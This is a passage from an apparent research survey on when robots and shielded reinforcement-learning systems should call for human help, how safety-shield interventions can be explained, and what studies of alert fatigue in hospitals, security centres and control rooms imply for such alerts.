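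Rieder and colleagues define critical states similarly, as states where some actions stay within the risk threshold and others don't. A shield could therefore report these states from the risks it already stores, whether or not it intervenes. The trigger would fire even when the policy brakes correctly, which would suit the passengers in *When2Talk* who wanted to know that the car had noticed the pedestrian, but it would also fire at almost every crossing. The version based on Q has a further weakness, because a policy that doesn't recognise a danger will probably also underestimate the gap. No published study appears to compare either version with shield interventions as a cue for explanations.

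Hoque and colleagues use a related measure, which they call risk. It is 1 minus an estimate of how likely the robot is to complete its task if it carries on as usual, with later success counting for less. This measure covers any failure, even a harmless one, whereas a shield's risk covers only violations of the safety specification. In their simulated task, an arm has to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The measure is high when the ring is wedged against the cylinder's side, where the robot is stuck even though the state is familiar.

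### Combining signals and setting a budget

Hoque and colleagues' system asks for help when either novelty or risk is high, and both signals improved its performance. After training with a person's help, the robot threaded the ring on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, but in only 49 when the researchers removed either one of the signals. With a person available to help during the test, the full system succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 for novelty alone and 12 for risk alone.

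Its thresholds come from a budget. An engineer states the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help, for example 1 per cent, and the software sets each threshold so that 1 per cent of the states visited so far exceed it. Novelty triggered a request at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, so each signal was close to the budget but together they used almost twice as much. Anyone who adds a second trigger to shield interventions would likewise have to divide one budget between the two.

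The number of requests matters because each one interrupts something. Hoque and colleagues write the burden on a person as

B = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of times the person has to take over, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the average time spent helping. If switching costs 20 seconds, ten takeovers of 5 seconds each cost 250 seconds. Two takeovers of 25 seconds provide the same amount of help and cost only 90.

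They tested this with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With their system, the robots asked for help 7.9 times on average and completed 9.2 tasks, and the players found 33 pairs of cards. With an older method, which asks for help when it expects the person would act differently from the robot, the robots asked 22.1 times and completed 3.0 tasks, and the players found 17.7 pairs. In another condition, people watched all three robots constantly, without the game, and decided for themselves when to take over, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. In this test, the robots completed fewer tasks when people had to notice problems themselves than when the new system asked for help, even though the people watching had nothing else to do.

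A budget can also be a plain count. *PACT* (2026), a study of household robots, includes baseline methods in which a language model decides whether to ask the user a question. The model's instructions include the number of questions the robot has already asked and the daily limit.

None of these triggers depends on whether the person can help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for requesting help that takes this into account. Their robot explores tunnels and similar places, and an operator can help by marking a point on the map for it to go to. One neural network learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with the operator's help. The training penalises alerts that bring no progress and unanswered alerts after which the robot gets moving by itself.

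They compared it with two fixed rules. Under these rules, the robot sends an alert if it moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if it explores no new ground for 10 seconds. Such rules are crude, but they detect exactly the sort of poor performance that a shield ignores. Twenty people supervised a real four-legged robot for ten minutes under each condition, while also checking the robot's labels for objects it had found:

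| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Progress after an alert doesn't prove that the help worked, since the robot might have recovered alone. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. Although the learned alerts worked better, participants did not trust the robot significantly more with them or find them more useful. Most participants were novices, and the study covered only one kind of task, so the benefit may be larger or smaller in a car or a warehouse.

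### Interventions compared with the alternatives

No study appears to run all these triggers on the same shielded system. The table below is therefore an inference from how each one works:

| Problem that causes no intervention | Uncertainty or conformal prediction | Novelty detection | Progress rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal bowl in the microwave | Yes, if both bowls seem plausible | No, the kitchen is familiar | No |
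| Worn brakes | Probably not | Only if it tracks how the car responds | No |
| Object 4 metres away, sensor reads 8 | Not if the policy is confident | Only if the input looks unusual | No |
| Drone circles a park | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Four permitted risks of 10% | No | No | No |

Detecting the problem in the last row requires tracking the running total of risk. The problems in the second and third rows are more worrying, because a wrong model or a plausible but wrong sensor reading can keep every trigger in the table from firing. Detecting those faults requires evidence that isn't subject to the same error, such as a reading from a second sensor or a check that the car slows down as much as the model predicts.

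Interventions, in turn, catch problems that the alternatives miss. A policy trained behind a post-shield, and given the reward for the shield's replacement action, may propose "keep speed" in front of an obstacle. Only the shield's check reveals this problem if the policy's uncertainty is low, the road is familiar, and the car makes good progress because the shield brakes for it.

The triggers also differ in how much labor, data and training they require. A shield's interventions require no further data once it is running, but someone must first write the specification and the world model. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones, and would need new examples for a different kind of task. An expert had to label every step for the best version of Karli and colleagues' network. A novelty detector like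 the one in *ThriftyDAgger* needs several trained policies instead of one. The fixed progress rules require the least, but they still need tuning.

Triggers differ in how much they reveal about the cause, which is important for a system that is supposed to explain itself. An intervention identifies an action, and the shield's specification and model can supply the rule and the predicted danger. A conformal set can be just as informative, because its options form a question that a person can answer, such as "The plastic bowl or the metal one?" A progress rule gives a short but clear reason, such as "no new ground for 10 seconds". An entropy of 2 bits or a high variance between policies indicates only that the robot may need help, and the person who is called has to work out why.

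## What can be explained when a shield intervenes?

Whether an explanation of an intervention helps depends on what the person wants to know. Take the car at position 3 approaching an object at position 7. The policy proposes "keep speed", and the shield brakes instead. Someone might ask why the shield blocked "keep speed", why the car braked when it could have changed lanes, or why the policy proposed keeping speed.

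According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on research in the social sciences, most authors in the area think that every why-question asks why one thing happened rather than another, even if nobody states the alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a way to answer such questions by supposing that the alternative had happened and looking for what would have gone wrong. For example, a car may have taken road A because any other route would have taken longer.

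| Question | Implied contrast | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the shield block "keep speed"? | Allowing it | World model, safety specification and risk threshold |
| Why did the car brake? | Another safe action | The shield's rule for replacing actions |
| Why did the policy propose "keep speed"? | Proposing "brake" | The policy and its training |

### Why the shield blocked the action

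Rieder and colleagues explain a shield's decisions with three levels of trees, which they build from the risks that the shield already uses. Comparing these risks, calculated over h steps, with the threshold ε gives the four kinds of state, which determine what the shield allows:

| State | Condition | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | risk(s, a, h) ≤ ε for every action a | Every action |
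| Critical | risk(s, a, h) ≤ ε for some actions but not all | The actions within the threshold |
| Dangerous | risk(s, a, h) > ε for every action, but no violation yet | Only the action with the lowest risk |
| Unsafe | The specification is already violated | Nothing |

The level 1 tree explains which kind of state the system is in. It is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. A standard learning algorithm builds it in advance from the full list of states. Each question compares a feature of the state with a number, and engineers can add features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The finished tree classifies every state correctly, so it describes the shield exactly.

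Each answer in the level 1 tree covers a group of states. For a critical or dangerous group, a level 2 tree shows which actions the shield allows in each state.

The level 3 tree, called an execution tree, shows what could happen after one blocked action. The software assumes that the system takes this action once and then the safest available action at every later step. It then lists the sequences of events that end in a violation, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. Finally, it merges sequences that begin the same way.

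For the car, the three levels give these answers:

1. The object is between 3 and 10 metres away, so the state is critical.
2. The object is less than 5 metres away, so only braking is safe. At a greater distance, keeping the speed would be safe too.
3. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 one step later. From there, even braking brings the distance to the object down to 0 within two steps.

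An operator in a hurry can stop after the first line, while a developer might want all three.

Execution trees are easy to misread when chance is involved. The 0.08 for the blocked step north on the slippery ice is the combined probability of the sequences in its tree. The software stops adding sequences once that total passes the threshold, so the risk is at least 0.08 and may be higher. With a threshold of 0, a single sequence is enough to pass it, however improbable.

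All three levels also depend on the world model. In one of Rieder and colleagues' highway tests, a shielded agent crashed a few times during training because the model did not match the simulator exactly. A tree built from that model contains the same errors, so it can classify a state as safe shortly before a crash.

### How large the trees are

Rieder and colleagues measured how well a tree explains the shield by the tree's size. They counted its nodes, each of which is a question or an answer, and compared the total with the number of entries in the shield's lookup table. In the highway tasks, a car has to avoid other vehicles, and in the taxiing tasks, an aircraft has to stay close to a centreline.

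| Task | Table entries | One tree for the whole shield | Level 1 tree | Level 2 trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

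(For three lanes with variable speed, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes, just under 70 nodes for level 1 and an average of 36 for level 2.)

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the largest task, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting it into levels makes the explanation roughly five times smaller again. In the second taxiing task, splitting doesn't help, because a reader would go through trees of 33 and 5 nodes instead of one with 37. Some trees can also be much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, one level 2 tree has 81 nodes and all the others are small.

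On a laptop, the highway shields took between 0.1 and 50 seconds to compute, and the level 1 trees took 1.3 to 17.4 seconds. The level 2 trees took up to about 3.6 seconds each on average. That is a long time for an explanation computed while driving, because a car at 25 metres per second travels 90 metres in that time. Engineers could probably avoid the delay by computing these trees in advance, since each one covers a group of states.

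The number of nodes is a crude measure of how hard a tree is to understand. A tree with 57 nodes has 28 questions and 29 answers. If it is well balanced, a reader reaches any answer after at most five questions, but in a very lopsided tree it could take 28. The questions can also be difficult. For example, one feature in the highway tasks is the distance that would remain before a violation if the car accelerated. Such features keep the tree small by putting a calculation inside a single question. Rieder and colleagues report that another such feature would shrink the largest tree drastically, but that finding it requires more knowledge of the task.

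A user study is still only a plan, as is using generative AI to make the explanations understandable to non-specialists.

*Towards Responsible AI* calls the shield "a sort of black box" from the user's perspective and suggests that engineers could instead simplify the shield itself, accepting that it will intervene more often than necessary. For example, a shield that allowed only braking within 10 metres of an object would need to check only that distance. Its interventions would be easier to explain, but there would be more of them, because it would also block "keep speed" at 6 metres, where that action is safe.

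### Explaining why no shield can exist

Engineers sometimes find that no shield can enforce their specification, because the environment always has a way to force a violation. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, developed software that looks for the shortest demonstration of this. In one of their examples, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step, and the system responds with a whole number y. There are two rules:

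- If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
- If x is 2 or more, the present y must be less than x.

The environment can win by choosing 1 and then 2, and this sequence is the whole explanation. At the second step, y would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2, but no whole number lies between them.

Rodríguez and colleagues call this explanation unconditional because the environment wins with the same moves whatever the system does. In a conditional explanation, the environment's moves depend on the system's. The paper's example is a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. The unconditional explanation shows that the modelled wind is strong enough to push the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In the conditional one, the drone recovers from a gust, and then a stronger gust hits it from the opposite direction. This shows that the model unrealistically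 lets the wind reverse from one step to the next. An engineer would fix the first problem by limiting the wind's strength and the second by limiting how quickly it can change direction.

Unconditional explanations are also much quicker to find. After a few seconds of preparation, the faster of two methods took less than 14 seconds to search up to 100 steps ahead on each industrial benchmark. Searching only 10 steps ahead for conditional explanations mostly took between six and ten minutes. Rodríguez and colleagues prefer explanations that are short and depend little on the system's moves, but neither they nor Rieder and colleagues tested whether people find such explanations easier to understand.

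Rodríguez and colleagues' software helps engineers before a shield exists. The same idea could explain individual interventions by a worst-case shield, which has no probabilities to put in an execution tree, though they do not propose this use. When the water tank's shield stops the valve from opening at 95 litres, an unconditional explanation would be "the tank could overflow if 2 litres a second flow in and none flow out".

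### Why the shield chose this replacement

With a pre-shield, the policy picks an action from the allowed list, so the explanation for the choice has to come from the policy. With a post-shield, it comes from the engineers' rule for replacing actions. A rule like "always brake" leaves little more to explain, but other rules provide a better reason. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), a safety filter for simulated racing changes the driver's action as little as safety allows, so each correction could truthfully be described as the closest safe action to the one the driver chose.

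People may not accept a replacement if they hear only what was wrong with the original. In the online study in *REX* (2024), a robot could not carry out a user's request as given and did something else. When it explained only the type of conflict, 45.8 per cent of responses indicated that this was not enough to fully accept its solution. Other participants also received the reasons for the solution, and some said that this helped them understand the robot's limits and adapt later requests. The users had requested the original action, so they had a stake in it. A passenger may care less about a policy's rejected proposal, but would still see the replacement.

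### Why the policy proposed the action

The shield's explanation would be the same for any policy that proposed "keep speed" in this state, including one that chose its actions at random. The policy may have proposed it because of a wrong sensor reading, a reward that favours early arrival too strongly, or training that never discouraged blocked actions. A developer would fix each of these faults differently, but the shield's explanation tree would be identical for all three.

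Explaining an agent's policy requires evidence about how the policy chooses actions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes software that answers questions of the form "why not action B?" using a causal model and a decision tree that represents the agent's choices. The software finds a nearby situation in which the tree predicts B, and explains the agent's choice by the relevant difference between that situation and the current one.

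*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains two estimators on records of an agent's behaviour. One predicts the reward that will follow an action, and the other predicts the risk of future safety violations. Unlike a shield's risk estimate, both predictions assume that the agent will keep following its policy. Suppose that "keep speed" has an expected reward of 12 and a risk of 0.6, while "brake" has an expected reward of 9 and a risk of 0.05. This would suggest that the policy proposed "keep speed" because its training favoured reward over safety.

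Their software also groups similar states, graphs how the agent moves between the groups, and attaches both estimates to each group. If the agent has a shield with a backup policy, the graph labels each action a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices there. These labels would show a reader that the braking came from the shield.

The graphs are not very accurate, however. In a simulated navigation task, they predicted 63 per cent of an ordinary agent's actions, but only 32 to 34 per cent for three agents with added safety measures. For one agent with a backup policy, the label was correct 59 per cent of the time, little better than chance. For another it was correct 95 per cent of the time, but the label was easier to get right because the ordinary policy made most of that agent's decisions.

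Shefin and colleagues tested the explanations on 270 people, who watched videos of agents under attack by software that forced them to take harmful actions. Participants had to say what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They also had to pick the safer of two agents. The last column averages the published results for the three safety measures:

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Picked the safer agent |
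|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Graph with estimates | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The graph helped more than the estimates did, and combining them made little difference. Every participant received some explanation, so the study can't show whether any of these explanations is better than just watching the videos.

Another way to investigate a policy is to see what it would do in slightly different circumstances. *Towards Responsible AI* compares three simulated drivers approaching a pedestrian. For each one it calculates an "intention quotient",

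(p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min),

where p is the probability that this driver hits the pedestrian, and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any driver could achieve. In the original scene, the three drivers were almost impossible to tell apart. The software then varied the scene, for example by making the road less slippery or removing an obstacle that blocked the view. Across these variations, a cautious driver scored 0.14, one that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, and the third scored 0.86, which the thesis treats as evidence of an intention to hit the pedestrian.

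If all three drivers proposed the same unsafe action, the shield's explanation would be the same for each, although a developer should respond very differently to a driver that scores 0.86. In one test, generating and analysing 21 variations took about five minutes, so the method is better suited to investigating an intervention afterwards than to explaining it immediately. It can also misclassify a fault as an intention. The thesis gives the example of a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 and so appears to speed on purpose, although it is designed to follow the sign.

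If the policy is a language model, a person can ask it for its reasons. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a convincing answer may not reflect what influenced the model, and that people often find such answers persuasive even when the model's prediction is wrong.

### What people may wrongly infer

An accurate explanation of the shield could easily mislead people about the policy. The message "The car braked because an object was 4 metres away" may be true, but a passenger would probably conclude from it that the car's driving software detected the object and responded well, when the policy's proposed action was to keep going.

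Experiments on other kinds of explanation suggest that this is a serious risk. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people accurate explanations of simple predictive models, including decision trees, and tested whether they could tell what an explanation did and did not cover. People drew the most unsupported conclusions from the explanations that were easiest to understand, and those who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident. Rieder and colleagues' short rules about distances are designed to be easy to understand, so they may have the same drawback.

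*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) found a similar problem with systems that answer questions about images. The researchers deliberately impaired the systems' colour recognition, a flaw that should have been easy to notice. The explanations did not always help users notice such limits, and could make a system seem more competent than it was. With a shielded car, the similar mistake would be to credit the policy with caution that came from the shield.

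Adding more explanations may not correct the mistake. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had to answer questions that an explanation did not cover. The participants often made up plausible assumptions without noticing, and further explanations did not reliably correct those assumptions. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation can't show, says why, and offers another explanation that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

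A message about an intervention could follow the same pattern: "The driving policy chose to maintain speed. The shield braked instead, because the object was too close. This message does not explain the policy's choice." A developer could also receive a link to the policy's recent proposals and the sensor readings behind them. Nobody appears to have tested such messages for shields.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

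The closest evidence comes from a driving simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, summarised in *To Explain or Not to Explain*. People drove poorly when the car announced only its action, such as "The car is braking". They drove better when it gave only the reason, such as "Pedestrians ahead", and they preferred this message. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. A shield can supply such reasons from its specification and model, which is encouraging for drivers who need to react to the road. But the messages in the experiment were about the traffic, not a disagreement between two parts of the car's software, and participants did not have to find a fault.

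For developers, a better test would measure whether an explanation helps them find the fault. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) provides a suitable design. In its randomised trial, 70 people tried to identify why an agent had failed, some with explanations and some without. A trial for shields could use interventions with known causes, such as a wrong sensor reading, a badly designed reward or an overcautious world model. One group would see only the log, a second would see the log and the shield's explanation, and a third would see both plus evidence about the policy. If more developers blamed the wrong component with the shield's explanation than with the log alone, the explanation would be harmful, even if its trees were small.

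## What happens to people who receive many alerts?

People in an experiment read an explanation because they are asked to, but an operator may get the same explanation during a shift, after twenty others that led to nothing. No published study appears to follow people who receive messages about shield interventions for weeks or months. However, hospitals, security teams, refineries and air traffic control centres have used automatic alerts for decades, and there is a good deal of research on how their staff respond.

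### An accurate alarm can be mostly false

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and one of them needs a person. Its alarm catches 90 per cent of the cases that need a person and fires falsely on 2 per cent of the rest. On an average day it produces

0.90 × 1 + 0.02 × 999 = 0.90 + 19.98 ≈ 21 alerts.

The precision is 0.90/20.88, or about 4 per cent. Whoever receives these alerts finds one real case among every 23, even though the alarm classifies 98 per cent of all decisions correctly. ("False" here means that the case did not need a person. The software may have worked exactly as its designers intended.)

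Write b for the share of decisions that need a person, s for the share of those that the alarm catches, and f for the rate of false alarms on the rest. Then

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Change to the example | Alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 4% |
| The alarm catches every case | 21.0 | 5% |
| It fires falsely on 0.2% instead of 2% | 2.9 | 31% |
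| Ten decisions a day need a person | 28.8 | 31% |
| One decision every ten days needs a person | 20.1 | 0.4% |

A more sensitive alarm hardly helps, and improving the policy makes the operator's situation worse. If real cases become ten times rarer and false alarms stay the same, the operator gets nearly as many alerts as before, but almost none of them matter.

Ignoring this effect is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson analyzed the fallacy for software that looks for attacks on computers. Two decades later, it is still a main cause of alert fatigue, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of that field.

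### Warnings about drugs

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software checks the order and may warn about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such warnings. Clinicians dismissed between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of the warnings, depending on the study.

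Many of the dismissals were correct. In the studies that checked, pharmacists and doctors reviewed the patients' records and judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of the dismissals appropriate. Doctors commonly dismissed alerts because of information the software lacked, such as that the patient had already tolerated the drug or that the doctor planned to monitor the patient.

The review includes an intensive-care study from 2016 and 2017 that shows how little a dismissal rate reveals by itself:

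| Subject of the warning | Dismissed | Dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Staff dismissed warnings about kidney function and about doses at almost the same rate, but their dismissals of kidney warnings were right twice as often. Reviewers judged only a sample of the dismissals, and a small one for doses. If those dismissals are typical, staff wrongly dismissed about 12 of every 100 kidney warnings and 54 of every 100 dose warnings. An engineer who ranked the warnings by dismissal rate would miss this difference. Staff rarely dismissed warnings about older patients, but those dismissals were usually wrong.

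Wrongly dismissing an alert can hurt people. In five of the 23 studies, researchers looked for injuries from drugs after inappropriate dismissals, and Poly and colleagues list an increase in all five.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against equating dismissals with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. A dismissal may equally result from a duplicate message, a known exception or bad timing. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), however, 76 per cent of the doctors surveyed found alerts helpful, but 81 per cent felt overwhelmed by the number and 55 per cent admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. Such a dismissal may still be right, but only by luck or because that kind of warning is nearly always useless.

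The same researchers then removed two types of warning, which had produced about 13,000 alerts a month, and found no significant change in what doctors prescribed. Those warnings had probably not been influencing anyone. Some of the alerts might still have helped a patient, and ruling that out would take a much larger study.

Other warnings do change what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, notes that randomised trials support alerts that interrupt the doctor. Studies of passive alerts, which doctors can look at when they choose, also found positive results, but none was a randomised trial. Interrupting doctors is therefore the best-supported way to get a response, but it is also the main source of annoyance.

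### One reminder too many

People use "alert fatigue" to mean at least two things. One is overload, when someone gets more information than they have the time or energy to sort. The other is desensitisation, when an alert loses its effect because the person has seen it so often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to find out which was occurring in a network of health centres in and around New York City.

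The study used three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians, covering about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 drug warnings. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more useless alerts should accept fewer of the alerts they receive. If desensitisation was the cause, clinicians should accept a new reminder often at first and then less often over time.

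The typical clinician accepted 19.4 per cent of reminders and almost no drug warnings. The number of patients or visits made no difference, but the acceptance rate for reminders was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10 per cent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

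A 30 per cent reduction is large enough to cancel the benefit of the extra reminder. Take a clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20 per cent of them, and apply the reduction step by step:

| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49 |

The clinician ends up acting on fewer reminders after the software adds two more. Ancker and colleagues don't make this calculation, which assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower rate. Their study compares clinicians with each other, so the ones who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload alone. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured feature of the patients, such as how many drugs they took, explains this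 result.

About a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug warnings were repeats. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed its repeats 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.9 per cent for those who had accepted it. For drug warnings the figures were 99.9 and 58.4 per cent. Repeating a warning that someone has already rejected is close to pointless, perhaps because whatever made it wrong the first time usually still applies.

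Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, started well and then declined, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and the paper cites a study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

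### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors raise an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure or oxygen level looks wrong. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

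Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms for dangerous heart rhythms, and 88.8 per cent were false. A patient brushing their teeth can set off a false alarm. Even the true alarms seldom required action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The hospital's own choices caused some of this noise. The manufacturer's default for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to a beep. Patients with constant atrial fibrillation then set off repeated alarms about a condition everyone already knew about.

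Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

A single case can't show how false alarms affect nurses in general. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers put cameras in the rooms of 40 children and timed how long 36 nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. They then compared these times with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action:

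| Unneeded alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care (minutes) | Modelled response time, general ward (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

This is what alert fatigue would look like. But as the researchers acknowledge, the study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. A nurse may also reasonably take longer to check on a child whose last 80 alarms meant nothing.

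Christopher Bonafide and colleagues later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, for 551 hours, and this time they did adjust for such factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response times. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms had needed any action, or about one in 235. The median response took 10.4 minutes, but it varied in ways that make sense:

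- Nurses reached a child with an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes.
- They took 5.5 minutes if the same child had already had an alarm that needed action, and 10.7 minutes otherwise.
- They took 11.7 minutes if the child's family was in the room, and 6.3 minutes if not.

An alarm is less urgent when a parent is at the bedside, because the parent can call for help. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary by Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the study took place, adds that nurses responded to the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. The nurses seem to have been very good at guessing which alarms mattered, since nurses who had simply become desensitized to alarms would have been slow to answer those too.

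Fifty alarms is a small sample, though, and other results are harder to interpret. Response times grew slightly with each hour of a shift. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded in 4.4 minutes, and more experienced nurses in 8.8. The experienced nurses may have become desensitised, or they may have learned which alarms could wait.

Much of the other research on hospital alarms measures something else entirely. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition. The most common way to measure alarm fatigue was a questionnaire, six of the publications used observation or direct measurement, and only two used laboratory experiments. A questionnaire can establish that nurses are sick of alarms, which matters for their wellbeing, but not that they miss the important ones. (In one hospital interview quoted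 in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a participant reported no fatigue at all, because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.)

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers newer devices that patients wear. Of 48 studies that looked at the devices' alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and 4 a mixture. In some of the studies, staff had deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms after earlier experience of fatigue. It is also unclear how well hospitals can undo the problem. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits of quieter units varied between studies. They found little direct evidence that the benefits lasted or that staff watched patients better.

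### Security teams and control rooms

In a company's security operations centre, analysts sort through alerts from software that detects attacks on its computers. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites a figure of over 17,000 alerts a week for a typical large company, more than 51 per cent of them false. That is about one alert every 36 seconds. If each took five minutes to investigate, the company would need about 35 analysts working full-time on alerts alone.

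A precision of nearly 50 per cent would be high for the alerts a ward nurse receives, so the problem here is mostly the volume. The 2026 survey of security operations centres formally defines alert fatigue as occurring when any of three quantities exceeds what the site can tolerate: the share of alerts that get no decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the decline in the quality of their decisions. The first quantity includes alerts that go unread because nobody has time for them, however attentive the analysts are. A centre with too few staff could therefore meet the definition on its first morning. The definition is useful for judging whether a centre can handle its alerts, but meeting it doesn't show that the analysts have changed.

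In interviews for *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that many of the alarms analysts called false positives were correct detections of legitimate behaviour, such as an administrator doing something that an attacker might also do. The detection rule had worked, but the analyst had nothing to do. Many of a worst-case shield's interventions are of the same kind.

Refineries and chemical plants have done the most to quantify how many alarms one person can handle. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so a message that needs no response shouldn't be an alarm. It treats about 150 alarms a day per operator (roughly one every ten minutes) as very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 (roughly one every five minutes) as the most that is manageable. EEMUA 191, a British guide, recommends a similar long-term average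 and no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance.

These limits are working benchmarks for control rooms and may not suit other jobs, but they give a sense of scale. An intensive-care nurse with two patients in the units that Drew and colleagues studied would have been within earshot of about 374 alarms from those two beds if on duty for a full 24 hours. The 21 alerts in the opening example are far below either limit, so an operator would have time to check them all, but their precision is low.

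### Air traffic controllers

The best-known evidence against alert fatigue comes from aviation. When software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together, it sends the air traffic controller a conflict alert. Investigators had partly blamed some collisions on a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers ignore true alerts or respond late because so many earlier ones were false. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in radar data on 495 real alerts.

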